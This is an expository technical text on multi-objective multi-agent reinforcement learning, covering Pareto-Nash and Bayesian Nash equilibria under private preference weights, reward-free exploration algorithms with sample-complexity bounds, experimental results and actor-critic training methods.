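Lin and colleagues prove that a joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the scalarised game for some profile of positive weights.

In a Nash equilibrium for positive weights, no agent can reach a vector that dominates its present one by changing only its own policy. Such a change would raise at least one objective and lower none, so it would also raise the agent's weighted sum, which contradicts the Nash condition.

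A Pareto-Nash equilibrium always exists, because for any positive weights, such as equal ones, the scalarised game has a Nash equilibrium, which is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The other direction starts from a Pareto-Nash equilibrium and must find weights that support it. The proof does this for one agent at a time, holding the others' policies fixed, so different agents may end up with different weights. Shapley already noted that giving both players the same weights finds some equilibria but not all of them. For example, suppose commuter X rides alone in the taxi and commuter Y takes the train. X stays in the taxi only if its weight on cost is at most 4/7, and Y stays on the train only if its weight on cost is at least 4/5. This outcome is therefore stable with weights of 0.3 for X and 0.9 for Y, but not with any shared weight.

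### Occupancy measures

In the proof, finding the supporting weights requires knowing the shape of the set of reward vectors that one agent can reach while the others' policies stay fixed. In a one-shot game, an agent that mixes its actions gets the same mixture of the actions' reward vectors, so the set consists of all mixtures of finitely many points.

In a Markov game, mixing two policies state by state does not mix their reward vectors. Suppose an agent first chooses road A or road B. Road A gives (1, 0). On road B the agent chooses again, between x, worth (0, 1), and y, worth (0, 0). Consider two policies:

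- Take road B and choose x there, which gives (0, 1).
- Take road A, and choose y if ever on road B, which gives (1, 0).

If the agent averages the action probabilities in each state, it takes each road half the time and chooses x on half of its trips along road B. It gets (0.5, 0.25), not the average vector (0.5, 0.5).

Occupancy measures solve this problem. For each step h, state s and action a, an occupancy measure gives the probability θₕ(s, a) that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. A list of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it meets three conditions:

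1. No entry is negative.
2. At step 1, the entries for the starting state sum to 1 and all others are zero.
3. At every later step, the entries for each state sum to the probability of arriving there from the step before: Σₐ θₕ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ θₕ(s, a) Pₕ(s′ | s, a).

Here Pₕ averages over the other agents' fixed policies. The three conditions give finitely many linear constraints, and the entries at each step sum to 1. The possible occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, a bounded convex shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

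The agent's expected total reward vector is the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of θₕ(s, a) times the corresponding reward vector. This sum is linear in the occupancy measure, and linear functions map polytopes to polytopes, so the reachable reward vectors also form a polytope.

In the example with two roads, the average of the two occupancy measures puts probability 0.5 on road A, 0.5 on road B with x, and 0 on road B with y. Dividing each entry by the total for its state turns an occupancy measure back into a policy. Under the resulting policy, the agent takes each road half the time and always chooses x on road B, which gives exactly (0.5, 0.5).

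### Why flat faces matter

Let v be the agent's reward vector at a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. The agent needs positive weights λ for which λ · (c − v) ≤ 0 at every corner c of its polytope of reachable reward vectors. Then v would be best for those weights, because every reachable vector is a mixture of corners.

Suppose there are no such weights. Then, by Farkas' lemma, some combination of the differences c − v with non-negative coefficients has no negative entry and at least one positive entry. Dividing it by the sum of the coefficients gives p − v, where p is a point of the polytope that dominates v. But nothing the agent can reach dominates v, so the weights exist.

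The argument fails for shapes with curved edges. In a disk of radius 1 around the origin, no point dominates (1, 0), but (1, 0) is best only for an agent with all its weight on objective 1. Moving a small distance t along the edge gains about t on objective 2 and loses only about t²/2 on objective 1, so for any positive weight on objective 2, a small enough move increases the weighted sum. Shapley gave the same warning in a footnote about spheres. The warning applies to games with infinitely many actions, where the reachable set may be curved.

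### What a zero weight breaks

If weights may be zero, the theorem instead describes weak Pareto-Nash equilibria, which are exactly the Nash equilibria of scalarised games with non-negative weights. The proof in this case requires only that the set be convex, so it still holds if the set has curved edges.

Lin and colleagues show the difference between Pareto-Nash and weak Pareto-Nash equilibria with a single agent that acts once and has two actions, worth (0, 0) and (1, 0). Choosing (0, 0) is a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium because no deviation improves objective 2, but it is not a Pareto-Nash equilibrium because (1, 0) dominates it. An agent with weights (0, 1) is indifferent between the actions, so (0, 0) is one of its best choices. Any positive weight on objective 1 makes the agent prefer (1, 0).

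The corner weights in Game20 had the same effect. When Row ignored objective 2, it often settled where it could have raised that objective without lowering any other. If weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, almost surely none is exactly zero, and every exact Nash equilibrium of the scalarised game is then a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Zeros are more likely when a designer sets the weights by hand and tells an agent to ignore an objective.

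### The weak Pareto-Nash gap

The Nash gap needs a weight profile. Lin and colleagues define a weak Pareto-Nash gap that doesn't. When agent i deviates, each of its objectives changes by some amount, and the smallest of these changes is what the deviation guarantees on every objective:

Weak gap(π) = max over agents i and policies π′ᵢ of the smallest entry of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)

The weak gap is zero exactly at a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

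The weak gap never exceeds the Nash gap, whatever the weight profile, because a weighted average is never below the smallest number in it. A deviation that gains 4 on one objective and 1 on the other counts as 1 in the weak gap and as between 1 and 4 in the Nash gap, depending on the weights. A joint policy with a Nash gap of ε under at least one weight profile therefore has a weak gap of at most ε.

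Lin and colleagues prove that the weak gap equals the smallest Nash gap over all weight profiles, so a small weak gap means only that the joint policy would be nearly stable for some weights. When X takes the taxi alone and Y takes the train, the weak gap is zero, but the Nash gap is 4.5 if both commuters put a weight of 0.7 on cost. In the matching game, the weak gap is zero for every joint policy, even when the players have opposed weights and their policies keep circling. When the agents' weights are known, the Nash gap under those weights is a better measure of stability.

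When the game is fully known, the weak gap can be found by solving one linear program per agent. The program searches the agent's occupancy measures for the deviation with the largest guaranteed gain. Pareto-Nash and weak equilibria both have a gap of zero, so distinguishing them requires a second program, which maximises the sum of the gains over all objectives, subject to no objective getting worse. This maximum is 1 for the agent choosing (0, 0), whereas at a Pareto-Nash equilibrium it is zero for every agent.

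Lin and colleagues also computed both gaps for approximate equilibria of many small games, with up to four states and four steps. The weak gap never exceeded the Nash gap. A theorem already guarantees this, so the result is mainly a check on the code.

### Exploring before anyone states a weight

Weights do not affect the transition probabilities or the reward vectors, so one good model of the game can be used for every weight profile. Lin and colleagues' two-phase algorithm builds that model first.

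**Phase 1** ignores the rewards as goals and looks for whatever is still uncertain:

1. For every step, state and joint action, the learner keeps a visit count n, the average reward vectors and the frequencies of the next states.
2. It computes error margins for the rewards and the transitions. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.
3. It gives all agents the same exploration reward, which is large where either margin is large.
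4. It plans the joint actions that maximise the total exploration reward, plays one episode, updates the model and repeats.

**Phase 2** takes a weight profile, forms the weighted sums of the estimated rewards and computes a Nash equilibrium of the learned game. It needs no new data, and users can repeat it for any number of weight profiles.

In step 4 the learner must choose the best joint action, not just an equilibrium of the exploration game. Suppose (L, L) yields an exploration reward of 1, (R, R) yields 0.1, and mismatched actions yield 0. Then (R, R) is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent gains by switching alone, and agents that play it neglect the more informative (L, L). In an earlier version of the paper by Lin and colleagues, from September 2025, the learner explored by playing an equilibrium of the exploration game.

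One dataset works for infinitely many weight profiles because, if every entry of the estimated reward vectors is within some margin of the truth, every weighted sum is within the same margin. This holds for any weights, even those that depend on the data. Each joint policy's value in the learned game is therefore within some η of its true value, for every agent and every weight vector. At an equilibrium of the learned game, no agent can gain by deviating in that game. In the true game, a deviation from the same equilibrium can gain at most 2η, since the values before and after the deviation may each be off by η.

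*A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) presents a similar algorithm for Markov games. Every equilibrium of the game it learns is approximately an equilibrium of the true game. According to Lin and colleagues, this guarantee covers a finite number of reward functions, which the user must fix in advance.

The guarantee applies to whichever equilibrium the solver returns, but querying every weight profile may not reveal every Pareto-Nash equilibrium. For example, in the region of Game20 with three equilibria, the solver might return (R, R) every time and never (L, L), which both players may prefer.

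### How much data the guarantee needs

With high probability, Phase 1 is accurate enough for a Nash gap of at most ε under every weight profile after a number of episodes of order

H⁴S²A/ε²

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors, which are the only other place where the numbers of agents and objectives appear. Halving ε takes four times as many episodes, and doubling H takes sixteen times as many.

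Knowing the weights in advance hardly improves the bound. For a single fixed weight profile, Lin and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, with a constant of 450 instead of 1,568. Unlike the algorithm for all weights, the fixed-weight algorithm computes in every episode an optimistic value for each agent's best deviation and a pessimistic value for the policy it is about to play. With high probability, the difference is an upper limit on the Nash gap, whereas a search for profitable deviations gives only a lower limit. The algorithm returns the policy with the smallest upper limit.

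The September 2025 version had a much looser bound for the two-phase algorithm, of order H⁸S²N²M²A/ε² for N agents and M objectives. For ten steps, two agents and two objectives, that is 160,000 times the new bound. For a single agent with d objectives, *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu and Braverman, 2020) gives a nearly optimal bound of order min{d, S} · H³SA/ε². With two objectives, ten steps, 100 states and the same number of actions, the new multi-agent bound is 500 times as large as this one. Some of that factor may come from the proof and not from the presence of other agents, so the bound may still be improvable.

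The constants make the bound impractical even for tiny games. For a game the size of Game20, with one state, one step, four joint actions and noisy rewards between 0 and 1, the bound requires about 16 million plays to reach a Nash gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence. A direct calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average, shows that about 1,300 plays of each joint action are enough, or 5,200 in total. The bound is more useful as a guide to how the required number of plays grows.

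It also rests on three conditions that many applications do not meet:

- **Joint actions.** The learner has to try every relevant joint action, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents.
- **Centralised data.** One learner chooses everybody's actions during Phase 1 and sees everybody's rewards. Agents could do this themselves if they shared all observations and broke ties in the same way, but rival firms have little reason to.
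- **An exact Nash solver.** Phase 2 assumes one, although computing Nash equilibria is hard in general. A solver with an error of α raises the guaranteed gap from ε to α + ε.

The 2025 version partly avoided the first and third conditions. It included an algorithm that learns a correlated equilibrium for known weights, and the amount of data the algorithm needs depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has. The revised paper omits this algorithm and lists correlated equilibria as future work.

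### Four environments with hidden rewards

Lin and colleagues tested weight-free exploration in four environments, each with two agents and two objectives. Each contains a valuable option that agents rarely find by acting at random:

- In **Resource Race**, agents on a 12 × 12 grid collect red and blue resources, one objective per colour. A red source lies near the start and three blue ones lie in the far corner.
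- In **Predator Prey**, both agents share the reward for each catch, but each pays for its own movement. Hares near the start are worth 0.5 each, and a stag in a distant den is worth 5.
- In **Traffic Control**, two neighbouring signals trade the number of vehicles served against fairness between queues. Keeping the main road green for 20 steps in a row unlocks a much higher flow.
- In **Negotiation**, agents repeatedly demand a low, medium or high share. An agent that demands a low share 12 times in a row earns a reputation, after which its low demands pay both agents more.

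Five methods used the same Q-learning tables and 8,000 training episodes. The two-phase method spent its first 2,000 episodes seeking out rarely tried actions and ignoring rewards. An ablation replaced this with 2,000 episodes of random actions. The other three methods had no separate exploration phase. One trained with equal weights only, one trained each agent with randomly drawn weights, and the third did the same but added an exploration bonus to the weighted reward.

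Lin and colleagues ran each method 10 times and tested each run on 60 randomly drawn weight profiles. For each agent, they looked for a better policy by training a new one for 600 episodes against the other agent's fixed policy, and by trying a few scripted strategies such as walking straight to the blue sources. The table gives the average Nash gap they found this way. Its last two columns come from a control experiment with 5 runs per method, in which the valuable option was easy to reach.

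| Environment | Two-phase | Other four methods | Two-phase, easy version | Other four, easy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Race | 3.1 | 15.5 to 18.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 to 14.0 |
| Predator Prey | 10.5 | 25.5 to 26.3 | 6.8 | 1.7 to 6.7 |
| Traffic Control | 7.1 | 13.7 to 14.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 7.0 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 18.5 to 20.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.3 |

In the original environments, the two-phase method always had the smallest gap and the highest average utility, and all the differences were statistically significant. In Resource Race, its agents averaged a utility of 19.0, compared with 9.0 to 13.2 for the other methods, and reached the blue sources in 30% of training episodes. The three methods without an exploration bonus reached the valuable option in fewer than 0.05% of episodes in every environment.

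The advantage disappeared in the easy versions, where every method found the valuable option. In the easy version of Predator Prey, training with equal weights did best, with a gap of 1.7 compared with 6.8 for the two-phase method. But equal weights did worst in Resource Race and Traffic Control, probably because a single policy cannot suit agents with different preferences.

The large gaps of the other methods come mainly from missed opportunities to benefit both agents, rather than from conflict between them. In Predator Prey, when one agent switched from a policy learned by one of these methods to its best alternative, the other agent's utility also rose, by more than 21 on average, because the agents share the catches.

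In Predator Prey, visiting the den, the valuable option, was not enough to lower the Nash gap. Agents that added a bonus to their weighted reward visited it in 37% of training episodes, close to the two-phase method's 40%, but their Nash gap was still 25.6, about the same as for agents that almost never went there. One possible reason is that the two-phase method also replays its exploration episodes three times, which gives it more chances to learn from each visit.

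The two-phase agents were also some way from equilibrium. In Predator Prey, their gap averaged 10.5, more than half their average utility of 19.2, and it averaged 43.4 for the worst weight profile in each run. Lin and colleagues trace the worst cases to pairs in which only one predator hunts, regardless of the agents' weights.

Lin and colleagues also tested a neural-network version for larger environments, on collecting items in a grid and on walking robots that carry a package together. They did not measure Nash gaps, so these tests provide less evidence about equilibrium. The method had the highest average utility in both environments, but with the robots the margin was small compared with the variation between runs (−32.5 ± 35.9 against −41.8 ± 36.3 for the next best method). In the published pseudocode, all agents in an episode have the same weight vector, and the exploration bonus is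 part of the weighted reward, so exploration is no longer weight-free.

Even the tabular experiment does not test the full algorithm, because it replaces the Nash solver of Phase 2 with two agents that learn separately. Each agent's learned policy depends on its own weights but not on the other's. In some games, such policies cannot form an equilibrium for every weight profile, however much the agents explore. Commuter X's best choice, for instance, depends on Y's weights. If X does not know them, it can at best choose the option that is better on average over their possible values.

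## The two-player game with private weights: Bayesian Nash equilibrium

An agent that does not know the others' weights can only consider how likely each weight vector is and what an agent with those weights would do. Game theorists call this situation a Bayesian game.

### Types and the common prior

When players don't know each other's preferences, player 1's choice depends on what it expects player 2's utility function to be. It also depends on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1's utility function to be, and so on. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) set out to avoid this apparent infinite regress.

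Harsanyi replaced the regress with a lottery in which chance draws a vector of attributes for each player from a joint probability distribution before play begins. Each player then sees only its own vector. The result is an ordinary game in which everyone knows the rules, including that distribution.

A player's attribute vector is its type, and the distribution behind the lottery is the common prior. A player's belief is the distribution of the other players' types, given its own type. A type can include anything a player knows privately, such as its costs or observations, but here it is just a weight vector. All players know which reward vector each joint action produces, but not how the others weight its components. If the weights are independent across players, a player learns nothing about the others' weights from its own, so its belief is the same whatever its type.

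Harsanyi also describes the lottery as a random draw of the players themselves from populations of mixed types. This description fits a driver who meets different drivers at the same junction every day.

A strategy in a Bayesian game is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every type. The rules form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i, every type θᵢ and every alternative action a,

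E[uᵢ(sᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ]

Here sᵢ is agent i's rule, s₋ᵢ and θ₋ᵢ are the other agents' rules and types, and uᵢ is agent i's weighted reward. E averages over the others' types. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, point out that such actions are optimal against the distribution of possible partners but may not be optimal against the partner an agent actually meets.

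### When an equilibrium exists

If each player has finitely many types and actions, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem. The theorem applies because we can treat every type as a separate player who acts only if the lottery picks that type, which gives an ordinary finite game. Harsanyi calls this version the Selten game. If Row and Column each had ten possible weight vectors, it would have 20 players.

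A weight can take any value between 0 and 1, so the existence result must cover games with infinitely many types. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that equilibria exist in a large class of such games. He, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games*, describe the result's two main conditions. The first is that payoffs are continuous, which always holds with respect to actions when the number of actions is finite. The second is that the players' information is absolutely continuous, meaning that any set of type combinations that would have probability zero if types were drawn independently also has probability zero under the actual prior.

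Independent types always meet the second condition, but perfectly correlated continuous types do not. If Row and Column always had the same weight, every pair (w, v) would lie on the line w = v, and independent draws would land on that line with probability zero.

When the information condition fails, a game may have no equilibrium, even with finitely many actions. He and colleagues cite a game without any equilibrium that Simon constructed in 2003, and a simpler one that Hellman constructed in 2014, which does not have even an approximate equilibrium. But an equilibrium can still exist when the condition fails. For example, if Row and Column in Game20 always share the same weight, each knows the other's weight, and it is an equilibrium for both to play L when the weight is at least 1/2 and R otherwise.

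Private weights usually make randomising unnecessary as well. He and colleagues recount that an equilibrium without randomisation exists if there are finitely many actions, types are independent and continuously distributed, and each player's utility depends only on the joint action and its own type. (With infinitely many actions this can fail. Khan, Rath and Sun gave an example in 1999 in which two players choose numbers between −1 and 1.)

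### Game20 with private weights

In Game20, matching on L gives both players (3, 1) and matching on R gives both (1, 3). Let w and v again be Row's and Column's weights on objective 1. Suppose w and v are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each player sees only its own weight.

Let p and q be the probabilities that Row and Column play L, now averaged over their possible weights. Row's gain from L depends on Column only through q, so its best response is the same as before: L when w is above 1 − q. A uniform weight exceeds 1 − q with probability q, and therefore

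p = q

Column's best response is L when v is above (2 − p)/3, which happens with probability

q = (1 + p)/3

The only solution is p = q = 1/2. In equilibrium, each player plays L when its weight is at least 1/2 and R otherwise.

Neither player randomises, but Row's behaviour looks like a coin toss to Column. When both players have known weights of exactly 1/2, the mixed equilibrium also has p = q = 1/2. Harsanyi proposed interpreting mixed equilibria as the behaviour of players who each act on private information.

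When the weights were known and Column's lay between 1/3 and 2/3, the game had three equilibria. With private weights it has only one, because Column's more extreme types tie down everyone else:

1. Column plays L if its weight is above 2/3 and R if it is below 1/3, whatever Row does. So q is between 1/3 and 2/3.
2. Row's cutoff, 1 − q, is therefore also between 1/3 and 2/3, and so is p.
3. This puts Column's cutoff, (2 − p)/3, between 4/9 and 5/9, which narrows the range of q to the same interval.
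4. Repeating the argument makes the interval three times narrower each time, until only 1/2 is left.

Players who take turns choosing best responses follow the same path. If Row starts by always playing L, Column responds with q = 2/3. Row then lowers p to 2/3, Column lowers q to 5/9, Row lowers p to 5/9, and Column lowers q to 14/27. Unlike the commuters who swapped places forever, these players also converge if both revise at once, and their distance from 1/2 shrinks by a factor of three every two rounds.

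### How the prior shapes the equilibrium

With private weights, Row's best choice depends on the distribution of Column's weight instead of its actual value. Suppose both players know that v is uniform between 0 and 1/2, while w is still uniform between 0 and 1. In the only equilibrium, both players always play R. A Row with a weight of 0.9 played L under the original prior but now plays R, although its preferences are the same.

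The spread of the weights matters too. Let both be uniform within a distance d of 1/2. As long as the results stay between 0 and 1, the best responses become

p − 1/2 = (q − 1/2)/(2d)

q − 1/2 = (p − 1/2)/(6d)

One revision by each player therefore multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1/(12d²). For weights spread over the whole interval, d is 1/2 and the factor is 1/3. If d is below about 0.29, the factor is above 1, so alternating best responses lead away from the equilibrium at p = q = 1/2, which still exists, and towards one of two others. For d = 0.2, one of these has Row always playing L and Column playing L about 92% of the time. The other is the same with R in place of L.

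The coordination problem from the game with known weights therefore persists when uncertainty about the weights is small, but disappears when the uncertainty is large.

### What privacy costs

A unique equilibrium can still be a poor one. With weights spread over the whole interval, all four joint actions are equally likely, so the players fail to match half the time. For example, if w = 0.6 and v = 0.2, Row plays L and Column plays R, and Row gets 1.4. Row would have got 1.8 by playing R, but it had to choose without knowing Column's weight.

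If Column plays L half the time, Row's average payoff vector is (2, 1.5) from L and (1.5, 2) from R. A Row with weight w ≥ 1/2 plays L and expects 1.5 + 0.5w, which averages 1.875 over those weights. The average over lower weights is also 1.875. The same calculation for Column gives 2.125.

Now let the players observe each other's weights and coordinate on Column's favourite match, (L, L) when v is at least 1/2 and (R, R) otherwise. Both are equilibria wherever the players use them. Row then averages 2 and Column 2.5, so privacy costs Row 0.125 and Column 0.375. The comparison depends on which equilibrium the players would choose if they knew the weights:

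| | Row's average utility | Column's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| Known weights, Column's favourite equilibrium | 2 | 2.5 |
| Known weights, Row's favourite equilibrium | 2.17 | 2.44 |
| Known weights, mixed equilibrium where there is one | 1.83 | 2.35 |

In the last case, Row does slightly worse than with private weights. Knowing the weights is certain to help both players only if they can also agree on a match.

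Column could restore the outcome in the second row without revealing its weight by sending Row one bit of information, an announcement of L or R, before they play. Row's best response to a credible announcement is to copy it. Column then has no reason to lie, since it prefers (L, L) when its weight is at least 1/2, and it gains nothing by announcing one action and playing the other. However, there is also an equilibrium in which Row ignores the announcement.

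### The claim that the concept does not apply

*Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li et al., AAAI proceedings, March 2026) makes a claim that conflicts with this example. Its Theorem 1 states that Bayesian Nash equilibrium is "inapplicable" for agents who know only that the others' weight vectors are uniformly distributed. Li and colleagues conclude that reaching such an equilibrium requires direct access to all the agents' utility functions or a structured model of them.

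Li and colleagues argue as follows:

1. An agent that receives no signal about the others' weights keeps the uniform prior as its belief.
2. The others' actions depend on their own weights, so they are not measurable with respect to the agent's own type. Roughly, this means that the agent cannot work out those actions from what it knows.
3. The agent therefore cannot average its weighted reward over the others' types, and its expected utility does not exist.
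4. Without an expected utility it has no best response, and without best responses there can be no equilibrium.

Step 2 is correct when types are independent and the others' actions vary with their weights, but step 3 does not follow from it. To average over Column's possible weights, Row needs Column's rule to be a measurable function of Column's weight, not of Row's, which Li and colleagues assume when they define strategies. "Play L if v is at least 1/2" is such a rule, and averaging over it gives L and R a probability of 1/2 each. If agents had to observe types before averaging over them, Bayesian Nash equilibrium would also not apply to sealed-bid auctions with independent private values, which are among its standard applications.

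Game20 with private weights is a counterexample to the theorem. Its weights are independent, uniform and unobserved, as the theorem assumes, yet it has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Independent weights always satisfy Milgrom and Weber's information condition, so an equilibrium exists in any one-shot game with independent private weights, finitely many actions and bounded rewards.

Theorem 1 also contradicts another theorem in the same paper. Theorem 3 guarantees an equilibrium, under the usual compactness and continuity assumptions, if each agent's weights are a continuous function of its private observation. For example, each agent could privately observe a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and use it as its weight on objective 1. This game has an equilibrium by Theorem 3, yet Theorem 1 implies that the equilibrium concept does not apply to it.

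The agents in Theorem 1 already know the prior used in the definition of Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The theorem therefore cannot be defended by interpreting a "structured model" of the others' utility functions as just the prior.

Knowing others' weights can still improve outcomes and make learning easier. Li and colleagues trained agents in nine environments. In all nine, agents that saw everyone's weights had a higher average utility than agents that saw only their own, although the difference was negligible in one environment (−128.3 against −130.7).

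Li and colleagues take the poor results of the agents with private weights as support for Theorem 1. However, the weights in these experiments depended on the agents' observations, and Theorem 3 guarantees an equilibrium in that case. The experiments also measured utility rather than how much an agent could gain by deviating. In every environment, the highest average utility went to agents that used everyone's weights during training but acted without seeing the others' weights. This suggests that the others' weights helped agents learn, rather than that agents needed to see them to play well.

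### Learning with private weights

Agents may be able to learn an equilibrium by playing repeatedly, instead of computing it from a prior. What they can learn depends on what they observe after each round. *Learning to play Bayesian games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) analyses the possible steady states of such learning using self-confirming equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs agree with everything it observes, though they may be wrong about things it doesn't observe.

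Dekel and colleagues prove that if agents observe one another's actions and each agent's utility depends only on the joint action and its own type, the self-confirming equilibria are the same as the Bayesian Nash equilibria with the correct common prior. This result applies to private weights if the reward vectors do not depend on anyone's type. Row needs to predict how often Column plays L, and can learn this from Column's past actions. Row can therefore be wrong about the distribution of Column's weights and still choose correctly. In Game20, the players do not need to see each other's actions, because all four reward vectors are different and each player can infer the other's action from the vector received.

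This also weakens the case for equilibria in which agents hold conflicting priors. In one of their examples, a player privately sees a fair coin toss between L and R and copies the result. Two other players each choose between a safe payoff of 3/4 and a bet on the first player's action, which pays 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. One can only bet on L and the other only on R. If each thinks its side has a 90% chance, both bet. Once they have seen enough rounds to know the split is even, both choose the safe payoff.

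Observed actions are not enough if one agent's type affects another's reward, as can happen when types include observations of the environment. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which player R's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise, and R always chooses the action equal to its type. Player C chooses +1 or −1, and its payoff is the product of R's type and both actions, so C should always choose +1. But if C sees only R's actions, it may believe that R plays +1 when its type is −1 and tosses a coin when its type is +1. C's best choice under that belief is −1. R would still play +1 two thirds of the time, so C's observations never contradict the belief, and C keeps choosing −1.

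Dekel and colleagues show that if the weights stay fixed between rounds and the other two conditions hold, the self-confirming equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the game with known weights. The agents don't have to find out each other's weights, which is why Mannion and Rădulescu's learners could settle on a match in Game20 without seeing them.

When chance draws new weights every round, simple learners can find the cutoff of 1/2. Suppose each player predicts the other's next action from the share of all earlier rounds in which the other played L, then chooses the best response for its current weight. On average, each round moves both shares a small step towards the best responses p = q and q = (1 + p)/3. The shares and cutoffs all approach 1/2, so the policies themselves converge. Convergence is slow because the oldest rounds count as much as the latest. Reducing the error tenfold takes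 roughly 230 times as many rounds.

Results for more general games are weaker. In *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) treat each of finitely many types as a separate learner with its own no-regret algorithm. In every round, each type chooses an action, one type is drawn at random for each player, and only the drawn types play. They prove that play almost surely approaches the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria, which are the coarse correlated equilibria of this game between types. The learners need to know only their own utility after each round, not the distribution of anyone's types.

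This set contains every Bayesian Nash equilibrium but can be larger, and play can keep moving within it. Still, for a class of games that includes many auctions, Hartline and colleagues prove that its members achieve at least a fixed share of the highest possible total utility, counting the seller's revenue. In simultaneous first-price auctions whose bidders value extra items less the more they have, the share is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) extends this work from coarse correlated equilibria to correlated ones.

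In *Learning in Bayesian Games with Binary Actions*, Beggs (2005) proves that a learning rule converges to Bayesian Nash equilibrium in some games with two actions. Each player has a cutoff and plays the higher action when its type is above that cutoff. After each round, the player compares what the two actions would have earned. It lowers its cutoff if the higher action would have earned more, and otherwise raises it. The adjustment is larger when the player's type was close to the cutoff, because those rounds are the most informative about where the cutoff should be. Experiments with people fit this model fairly well. According to Beggs, participants seemed to use cutoffs, though they did not play the equilibrium immediately.

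Beggs's rule converges from any starting point in games where a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the other, and in potential games whose equilibria have cutoffs. Game20 with private weights meets the first of these conditions, since more L from one player makes L better for the other, but it does not meet Beggs's further assumption that each player has some extreme types who prefer one action by a clear margin, whatever the other player does. Column has such types, with weights below 1/3 or above 2/3, but Row does not. Even with a weight of 0.01, Row plays L if it is sure that Column will.

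## Training agents to anticipate each other's weights

In Game20 with private weights, each player only has to learn one cutoff. A drone flying in formation must learn to steer from every position, for every weight vector it might have, while the other drones are learning too. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* proposes two ways to train neural networks for such tasks. In the shared-weights method, every agent sees all the weight vectors when it acts. In the agent-attention method, the others' weights are available only during training, and each agent then acts on its own observation and weights.

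### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Like the learners in Game20, each agent has an actor to choose actions and a critic to evaluate them. The critic is needed only during training, to improve the actor, so it can use information that the actor will never have, such as the other agents' observations and actions. Researchers call this approach centralised training with decentralised execution.

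A central critic eases the moving target problem. If commuter X's critic also took Y's choice as input, the values it had to learn would be fixed, because a shared taxi always costs X 10 and a taxi alone always costs 20. In games with many steps, part of the problem remains, since the value of an action also depends on what the other agents do later.

In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) measured the benefit in four cooperative tasks where simulated particles move on a plane. Their score is the weighted reward of the best policy found for each team weight vector, averaged over weight vectors. In a task where three agents have to move into formation, agents with separate critics scored 37.8. A critic given all agents' observations raised this to 42.6, and one also given all agents' actions raised it to 44.0. The order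 was the same in the other three tasks, although adding the actions made almost no difference in one.

The shared-weights method has a central critic but not fully decentralised execution, because the agents have to keep telling each other their weights.

### A critic with one output per objective

In the shared-weights method, agent i's critic takes the state, all the agents' actions and the whole weight profile W. It returns a vector Qᵢ, which estimates the agent's total future reward on each objective, with later rewards discounted. After each step, training moves Qᵢ towards the target

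yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(s′, a′, W)

Here rᵢ is the reward vector the agent has just received, s′ the next state, a′ the next joint action and γ = 0.99 the discount factor. Qᵢ′ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps the target steady.

Suppose a drone receives (2, −1) and the critic's estimate for the next step is (10, −4). The target is then (11.9, −4.96). Its weighted sum is about 8.5 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and about −1.6 with the weights reversed. A critic that returned only the weighted sum could not recover the values of the two objectives when the weights changed.

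### Acting with everyone's weights in view

Training with shared weights repeats four steps:

1. Each agent observes its surroundings and the weight profile, and chooses an action. The algorithm adds random noise, which shrinks as training goes on.
2. A memory stores the states, actions, weights and reward vectors.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch of 128 stored steps and moves each critic towards its targets.
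4. It adjusts each actor in the direction that raises wᵢ · Qᵢ, where wᵢ is that agent's own weight vector.

For continuous actions, such as how hard to push in each direction, step 4 applies the chain rule. The critic's slope gives how much wᵢ · Qᵢ changes when the action changes slightly, and the actor's slope gives how much the action changes when the parameters change slightly. Multiplying the two slopes gives the direction of the update. The update ignores the effect on other agents' utility, so it is a neural-network version of the gradient play in the matching game. A perfect critic would not stop the cycling in that game, because the players there already followed exact gradients.

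The method also reuses what an agent has learned for other weights, a technique called generalised policy improvement. When it computes a target, it tries 32 candidate weight vectors. For each one, the actor proposes an action and the critic estimates the resulting reward vector, which the algorithm scores with the agent's real weights. For example, suppose the real weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the agent's policy for those weights would bring (4, 2), which scores 3, and its policy for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would bring (6, 1), which scores 3.5, the target uses the second policy's action because it scores higher.

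For a single agent with accurate estimates, choosing actions this way is never worse than following any one of the candidate policies. This guarantee does not hold when weights are shared, because the critic's estimate for a candidate weight vector assumes that the other agents see and respond to that vector, when they see the real one.

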